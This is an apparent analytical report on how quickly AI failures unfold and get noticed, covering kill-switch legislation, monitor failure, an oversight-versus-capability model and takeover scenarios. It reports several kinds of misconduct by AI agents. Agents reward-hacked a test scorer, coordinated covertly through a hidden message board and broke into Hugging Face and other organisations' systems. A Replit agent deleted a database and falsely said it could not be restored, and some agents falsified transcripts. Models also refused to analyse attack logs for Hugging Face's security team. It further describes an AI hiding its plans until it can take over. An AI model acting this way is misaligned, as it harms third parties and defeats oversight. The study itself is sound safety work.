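AI should also speed up the work of noticing and responding to danger. This objection threatens the whole argument, which depends on how fast the harm grows relative to the response. In the formula for doubling harm, h × 2^(T/d), dividing both the response time T and the doubling time d by ten leaves the result unchanged.

Some of the best defences don't require anyone to think quickly. The 2010 trading pause needed only a trigger chosen beforehand. A rate limit instead prevents harm from doubling. If the hospital's agent can place only 50 orders an hour, it can make at most 50 mistakes an hour. Naito reports that a large server for scientific preprints similarly limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026.

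Delaying irreversible actions keeps the harm reversible for longer. The hospital could hold every unusually large order for 12 hours before sending it, which would matter little for gloves but could be dangerous for blood products. It could also write down in advance which signs warrant a shutdown, guidance that Knight Capital lacked, and authorise the night porter to stop the agent when they appear.

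Governments are less well prepared. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, found no common framework for analysing such emergencies and no clear threshold for declaring one. Their proposals cover most of the response time:

- To notice sooner, governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, improve their tests and track computing resources.
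- To decide sooner, developers should write escalation procedures and rehearse them. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers.
- To act sooner, developers should prepare containment measures that are rapid and flexible.

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also note that people can run and modify open models with little oversight, which puts some systems beyond the reach of a developer's plan.

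The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5, borrowed from military intelligence. Analysts would watch for seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. At level 4, incidents are widespread in real use or a single case shows several indicators, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The institute thinks loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once, and the scale is useful only if events spend some time at each level.

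### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the federal government the power to shut down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The bill has not become law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

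The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down completely. It would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its actions from monitors.

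If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

Supporters of a bill to require kill switches say that no law requires developers to keep a working off switch. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) objects that the government had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models in June. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. So the government can already stop a frontier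 model, though clumsily. It lifted the controls later that month.

In a fast failure, the useful part of the bill is the requirement that the company keep a switch it can use at once. The government's order would come later, because the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident has happened. Slammer would have finished spreading before that consultation began. An order could still help with a failure that lasts for days. The bill also requires the department to consider mandating graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, when there is a credible risk of an incident, so the eventual rules might make companies prepare to act earlier.

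The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it's unclear whether it would cover the break-in its sponsors cite, though a model inside another company's servers has arguably left the test. A switch at the developer's data centre also doesn't stop a copy running elsewhere. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that capable models might copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three.

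Shutting down a model can also cause harm. If thousands of hospitals order supplies through one model, switching it off causes the mass stoppage described earlier. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. That option would help only if a working replacement existed.

### How automatic defences fail

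However, an automatic defence can fail for the same reasons as the system it guards against. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one dangerous action in a thousand. If they share every blind spot, all three will miss one in ten, and the second and third monitors add no protection. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns about this kind of layered defence because models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case add that if AI systems help to write the monitors and logging software, a misaligned system could weaken the oversight from inside.

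Authorisation can also be slow, even when a monitor spots trouble quickly. Sometimes the defence's own rules delay the response. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face's security team asked leading AI models to analyse the logs of the break-in, the models refused because the logs contained attack code. The team had to switch to an open model.

False alarms are another problem. A monitor might check a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one safe action in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If people check each alarm, they will soon stop taking them seriously, which is the complacency that Lermen predicts. If every alarm stops the agent automatically, the agent will get little done.

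How much this matters depends on how disruptive a stop is. An exchange can tolerate many needless five-second pauses, but nobody would tolerate many needless shutdowns of a model that thousands of hospitals use. Automatic defences therefore look strong where a stop is brief and causes little disruption, and weaker for the large, disruptive shutdowns that a catastrophe would call for.

### A model of the race

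The research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of the race between oversight and capability. In the model, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The successors are easier to oversee if this work is cooperative and harder if it is not. Uncooperative work also makes the successors more likely to produce uncooperative successors of their own.

Let q be the uncooperative share of AI work. It changes according to q′ = γ(F_u/F − q), where F_u/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced work and γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. The uncooperative output is F_u = (1 − O)(L + kq), where L is the amount of uncooperative work that well-meaning people and AI systems produce by accident, k is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and O is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both found and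 fixed.

The model's clock runs on the growth of AI labour, not on months. Its main assumptions vary a great deal in quality.

| Assumption | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | About 2.5% observed, doubled to allow for misses |
| Share of misbehaviour that monitors cover | 50% | Experiments in which monitors caught about 30–90% |
| Cooperative work that turns out uncooperative | About 6% | Worked backwards from today's share |
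| Self-reproduction of uncooperative work | Equal to cooperative work | Mostly theoretical argument |
| Productivity of evasion compared with monitoring | 2 to 1 | Judgement |
| Time to halve a known kind of misbehaviour | 4 months | Anthropic's published test scores |
| Time for AI labour to double | 5 months | Growth in revenue, computing and efficiency |

With these numbers, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything over 10% as high risk. At the start, developers have found and fixed about 28% of misbehaviour. If that figure held, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16%. But the figure falls because uncooperative systems work on evading the monitors, so the share climbs further.

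Either tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. Faster fixing alone can't get it much below 8%, because nobody can fix a problem they haven't found. On the central path, the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do to AI development. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain assumptions, 35% of the simulated futures ended well. Low observed misbehaviour made a good outcome more likely but never guaranteed it, since every good path had a bad one that looked almost identical.

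The forecast itself deserves little weight. The model assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can spread itself to later systems, but so far most of it can't. If only a tenth can, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%. But the model also assumes that the rate of accidental misbehaviour stays constant as systems grow more capable, which may be too optimistic. It leaves out false alarms and the possibility that people respond to bad news by spending more on safety.

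The model is more useful for showing where speed matters. EleutherAI notes that a faster takeoff would compress the same path into fewer months, but this holds only if developers also fix problems faster. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months while developers still needed four months to halve a known problem, they would be fixing problems half as fast relative to the growth of AI. In the model, that is enough to change the central path's outcome from a 25% uncooperative share to complete takeover.

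## How quickly recent AI incidents unfolded and were noticed

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 were slow compared with the Slammer worm. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models worked for between 10 and 34 hours on each run in which they attacked real organisations. People had time to respond, but mostly they either hadn't noticed the problem or had let the work continue anyway.

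### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

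The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they shared a service that supplied software packages, and during training in May some of them began using it to leave one another messages. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this, and also saw agents accessing the internet.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. People had noticed the failure and understood much of it within about a day. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

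It continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down, and the responders who investigated the next day discovered the administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service without the flaw they had found. But the incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or realise what it meant that the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

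By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

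The attack built up over several days. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July an agent obtained internal secrets from a Hugging Face server for the first time, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator access to several clusters, or groups of servers. By Monday they had also copied private data, a large number of credentials and four private code repositories.

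Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July, some of them preparation on other companies' systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, reports that the agents took 1,135 of those actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. Anyone judging the danger by the pace on 10 July would have badly underestimated the next day's activity. Even so, the agents averaged only about five actions a minute on 11 July, the busiest day.

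Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". It was probably on Monday 13 July, because Hugging Face's security team had cut off the agents' network access by 14:14 that day, when the last recorded action took place. The response took about 58 hours, measured from the first disclosure of secrets to that last action.

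Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but as noze explains, the company didn't prioritize them enough or connect them in time. An AI system that sorts the alerts eventually connected them. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

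A monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research network at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. From this exchange, OpenAI worked out that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

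Containment then took several more days. In the first hours of 20 July alone, responders disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

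### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their task was impossible. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own score. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task.

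The failure was purposeful, in that hundreds of agents spent days working toward the same goal of getting a passing score without doing the work. They showed no sign of wanting to do damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The test was also unusually likely to produce this behaviour. OpenAI had removed the safeguards, assigned the agents to find security flaws and let some of them work for far longer than customers can. OpenAI later found that running the models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how often a customer's coding assistant will break into another company, but better evidence about what happens inside AI companies,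 which run their newest models under test conditions before anyone else sees them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of runs that the first search had missed.

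These models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, in which they had to retrieve a piece of secret information from another machine. The internet was connected by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of anything to reach it.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and did so in four separate runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records.
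- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
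- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in the first three incidents on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It revised that judgement in September, after its researchers re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents with changed evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

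Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also concluded that the research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

The revised judgement is more convincing than the first, which relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never checked. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

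All four incidents look coherent. Each run was a long series of actions towards one end, and Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about the same company four times. But they don't fit the definition of purposeful failure perfectly, because Anthropic had assigned the goal. Anthropic just didn't want the models to pursue it at outsiders' expense.

Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

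### Data deleted in seconds or minutes

An agent can delete data much faster than it can break into a company, because deletion may take only a single command. In one case reported in September 2026, an agent deleted 48,000 files.

An earlier case shows how little the speed of the response can matter. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by the company Replit had erased a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. The agent then said nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin did.

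The harm from deletions like these is usually complete before anyone has read the log. A faster alarm wouldn't have saved Lemkin's database, though the agent's false statement could easily have delayed or prevented its recovery. Denying the agent permission to delete things helps, as does keeping a backup it can't reach.

Deleting the database didn't serve any apparent goal of Lemkin's agent, so incoherent failure is the closest fit, though a single run isn't enough to rule out a consistent mistake. Opus 4.7's deletions, by contrast, were part of a sustained attack.

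### The incidents compared

The table's times for the Hugging Face break-in start from the first disclosure of the company's secrets. The break-in appears twice because the two companies responded separately.

| Incident | First harmful action | First warning | Recognition | Containment | Damage | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in: OpenAI's response | 11 July 2026 | Alert on 27 June | 20 July | Began 19 July | Private data, credentials and code copied | Credentials replaceable, copying permanent |
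| Hugging Face break-in: Hugging Face's response | 11 July 2026 | Scattered alerts during the attack | By 13 July | 13 July | Same | Same |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | The model's written reasoning, which nobody was reading | 24 July | Runs ended | Live data copied, records deleted | Copying permanent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | The model's written reasoning, which nobody was reading | 24 July | Package removed after about an hour | 15 systems ran the package, one company's database entered | Package removable, exposure permanent |
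| Anthropic's research model | April 2026 or later | The model's written reasoning, which nobody was reading | 24 July | Model stopped itself | One company's application entered | Exposure permanent |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | None that anyone acted on | August | Run ended | Third parties' systems entered | Exposure permanent |
| Replit agent | July 2025 | None before the deletion | After the deletion | Too late to help | Live database erased | Yes |

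### Which stage took longest

The most damaging delay at OpenAI was in deciding what to do. Its responders had an alert and a partial diagnosis on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. They were in a better position than Knight Capital's technicians, who had only minutes, but they also left the system running.

But stopping the test that day might not have been enough. OpenAI halted its cybersecurity tests in early July, and the agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. Operators can shut a system down before they understand what went wrong, but they need that understanding to restart it safely. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it found without recognising that the agents were cooperating to find others.

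After the tests resumed, most of the delay was in noticing the problem. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of 19 July, and another five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. Halving those five and a half hours would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack there had already ended.

OpenAI has since changed its old practice, under which responders needed a reason to stop the test. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It expects the teams it pages for the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

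OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have achieved little if the responders had again decided to let the test run.

Hugging Face lost most of its time working out what was happening, because it had the signals but hadn't put them together. Once it knew about the attack and had found a model that would read the logs, AI tools helped it analyse them in hours rather than days.

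At Anthropic, nearly all the delay was in noticing the incidents. Once the company looked, it found the first three in about a day, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for around three months and the fourth for at least six. It had records of everything the models did, but like the 97 e-mails at Knight, those records were no use as a warning while nobody was reading them.

Automated monitors would help, but they can miss incidents. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which check a model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued so persistently that it was in a simulation that the monitors accepted the claim. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

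### What limited the damage

Much of the harm ended without anyone stepping in. At Hugging Face, the attack was already fading before the security team cut off the agents. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents still running had found little that would help them fool the scorer.

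The agents' narrow aim also limited the harm. They were looking for information about a test, so they mostly read and copied data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets its customers rely on. Agents with the same access and a goal that required destroying data could have done far more harm in the same 58 hours.

In Anthropic's incidents, PyPI's automatic security removed the malicious package, one model stopped itself, and the other runs ended. The victims known to have been unaware of the attack could not have limited it. Many working agents are meant to run indefinitely, and such an agent's run would not have ended after 34 hours.

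### Which incidents become public

These cases can't show how long people typically take to respond to a failing AI system. When someone stops an agent within seconds, the incident usually goes unreported, which makes responses in the published cases look slow. The longest delays are missing too, because nobody can report a failure that was never noticed. Failures in which a system sits idle also rarely make the news.

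Disclosures also depend on whether companies search for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had announced one, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. It later scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe, which makes it less likely that Anthropic has many more such cases. The scan doesn't show whether companies that haven't searched have similar cases. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

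The companies involved wrote most of the accounts of these incidents. Wijk and colleagues saw more than a thousand unredacted records and took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings. They didn't examine how OpenAI had responded, so the only account of the decision on 27 June, probably the most important in the incident, is OpenAI's.

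Some of the records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have much deeper access, with complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved to test whether an agent would do the same thing again.

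## Whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe would be sudden or gradual

OpenAI and Hugging Face each temporarily lost control of some servers. In a civilisation-scale catastrophe, people would die in enormous numbers or permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how long it would take. Some expect the decisive part to last days or even seconds, while others describe years in which most people get richer and nobody can point to the moment things went wrong.

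### A jump in capability

Nick Bostrom's case for a sudden catastrophe rests on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of the reading-group guide to his book, describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum essay that argues against so fast a takeoff, says existing institutions would have effectively no time to impede the system's growth if the takeoff lasted only hours or days.

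Bostrom's model is dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. At first most of the effort comes from people. Past a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as in Lermen's model. If R also halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and all the later doublings together take no longer than the first.

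A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings. Lermen's figures imply that effective compute doubles every 3.7 months. At that pace, ten doublings would take about three years, which is a moderate takeoff. To improve that much in two days, the system would need a doubling about every five hours. The comparison is rough because compute isn't the same as intelligence, but a fast takeoff would clearly need much faster growth than today's.

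*Superintelligence 6* says the most controversial assumption is that a human-level project would soon reach crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their working time, and Google's next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. AI agents now do much more of their developers' work than a search engine did when that example was written in 2014, so crossover looks closer. But a project that attracts a lot of money and talent can still be a long way from out-producing the rest of the world.

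*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that AI systems could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks, and notes that nobody has established a meaningful minimum for how long they would take to exceed human ability. This is a good reason not to rule out a fast takeoff, but only a weak reason to expect one.

### A system that waits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a catastrophe that would look sudden even if the system had been preparing for years. At first the AI works out that it could get more of what it wants by taking over, but it doesn't yet realise that it should hide this, so its developers can catch it. Later it learns that they react to what they see, so it behaves well and waits while it grows more capable.

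The system waits to act as long as another day would, on balance, raise its chance of success. Waiting is risky because people might discover the plan, replace the system or build a rival. If those risks are small, a system with a 90% chance of winning will wait until its chance is 99% or higher. When it finally acts, it chooses a method that leaves people no time to respond. In Yudkowsky's example, microscopic machines that have already spread around the world kill everyone within seconds. People would have been doomed for perhaps a week before that without noticing anything unusual.

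This scenario requires a system that keeps one goal over a long period, understands how its developers think, can fool their tests and has a weapon that works the first time. It also assumes that the system would want to take over, which depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky is more confident about the outcome than about the steps, and accepts that a young AI might misjudge its chances and try to escape too early.

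Yudkowsky predicts an early stage in which AI systems plot visibly, before they learn to hide it. A long record of increasingly capable systems that never plotted would therefore count against his account. Good behaviour after that stage would be little evidence of trustworthiness, because a hostile system waiting to act would look the same as a trustworthy one.

### What the physical world slows down

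Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. A chip factory takes years to build, a data centre needs a power supply, and a drug trial has to run until the patients' outcomes are known. The writer Kevin Kelly raised this kind of objection to a fast takeoff, arguing that progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. Sandberg (2018) similarly points out that large machines respond slowly, however fast the computer controlling them.

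Suppose physical work that AI can't speed up takes a share s of a project's time, and AI does the rest a times as fast. The project then goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/a) times as fast. If s is 20%, a thousandfold speed-up of everything else makes the project only about five times as fast, so a ten-year industrial build-up still takes about two years. The project could go a hundred times as fast only if the physical work took less than 1% of the original time.

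AI could reduce delays from physical work by simulating some experiments, running others in parallel and using factories that already exist. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls abrupt catastrophes "decisive" and describes how a superintelligent system might spread from computing into trade, manufacturing and power grids because these systems are already connected.

A stronger reply is that physical limits mainly slow the preparation. Countries spent decades building nuclear missiles that can reach their targets in about half an hour. An AI system could likewise spend years acquiring laboratories and robots for ordinary commercial reasons, then use them to cause a catastrophe in an afternoon.

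Destroying things also takes less industry than building them. At a talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a listener suggested that losing the power grid could already kill a large fraction of humanity. But an AI system that wanted to outlast people would need to keep its own electricity on, so it would first need robots or willing humans to run the power stations. A system with no consistent goal wouldn't be held back by the need to keep itself running.

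Physical limits therefore count heavily against the idea that a system could go from a laboratory to world domination in a few days. Yudkowsky's microscopic machines don't exist, and somebody would have to develop and test them. These limits matter much less if the system has had years to prepare, or if people have already put AI in charge of the factories.

### A breakdown after years of dependence

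In the route to catastrophe that Christiano considers most likely, AI systems do useful work almost everywhere before anything bad happens. They run warehouses, design robots, write most code and make most trades. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because few people understand the work and nobody can keep up with it. This might not be far off, since an economic impact that doubled every year would grow from a billion dollars to a trillion in about ten years.

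*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how such a world could break down. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good work is a way to gain influence. Testing for trustworthiness may only teach it to seem trustworthy. The system has a reason to cooperate only as long as people could still recover from a widespread failure of automation.

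The breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems would meet conditions unlike those in their training and fail. Their failures would make conditions even less familiar to other systems, and some of those would fail too. Flaws shared between copies of a system would help the failures spread, and frightened people would make further mistakes.

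In this cascade, some systems fail incoherently because the crisis has confused them, and others fail purposefully because they see an opportunity. Christiano thinks the purposeful failures separate it from an ordinary accident. Survivors can rebuild after an accident, but here they would face influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Developers train a system by small adjustments, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to fake it. Both stories in *What failure looks like* describe what happens if people don't solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, but Christiano said in the comments that his median expectation was that they would.

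Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken society over years, until some trigger brings about a collapse that people can't reverse. This can happen without any system seeking influence. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack critical networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

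Kasirzadeh's example is less gradual than the hypothesis it illustrates. The hypothesis is that a weakened society could fall to a modest shock, but the attack in the example causes simultaneous blackouts across three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. This makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the years of decline and how much from the attack.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This supports the claim that a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

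### A loss of influence with no single event

The other story in *What failure looks like* has no breakdown. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but not for hard-to-measure goals, such as preventing crime. An AI system told to improve the crime figures might discourage complaints. At first, people notice and choose a better measure. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to choose the measures too, and they judge that AI by another measurable result. The hospital's ordering agent, with its perfect shortage figures, is a small example of the same problem.

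Eventually the figures look excellent and people can no longer find out what is really happening. Christiano expects even experts to find the situation ambiguous, because people would be getting richer for a while and the forces taking control away from them would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions need people to work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up around 60% of GDP, and consumer spending around 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, and on soldiers who can refuse orders,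 has to take some account of what they want. If AI does the work and the policing, the government has less reason to consider their wishes.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies and countries face the same competitive pressure as the hospitals that shortened their waits for human approval. Young people have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which makes replacing them with AI even more attractive.

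Attempts to fix one institution can weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely on the state for money, while the state could fund itself without taxing them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say in anything. In the severe outcome, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

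Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their livelihoods tend to resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Workers displaced by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects regions to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

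Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it built up. The historical evidence is inconclusive, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it is weaker against the claim that people would lose in the end, because resistance can fail.

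Resistance could also turn a gradual process into an abrupt one. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

### Where the clock starts

Most accounts of a civilisation-scale catastrophe describe a gradual build-up followed by a sudden failure, so whether the catastrophe is sudden or gradual depends on when you start counting. Suppose a hospital replaces its purchasing staff with AI agents over five years, and one night all the agents stop. The failure took one night, or five years if it began when the first buyer left.

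| Account | What builds up slowly | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Research, until AI reaches human level | Minutes to days of explosive growth |
| Yudkowsky's hidden preparation | The system's chance of success | A strike lasting seconds |
| Breakdown in *What failure looks like* | Dependence on AI systems | A rapid cascade of failures during a crisis |
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Damage to institutions and trust | Collapse after a trigger |
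| Slow story in *What failure looks like* | Reliance on misleading measures | No final event needed |
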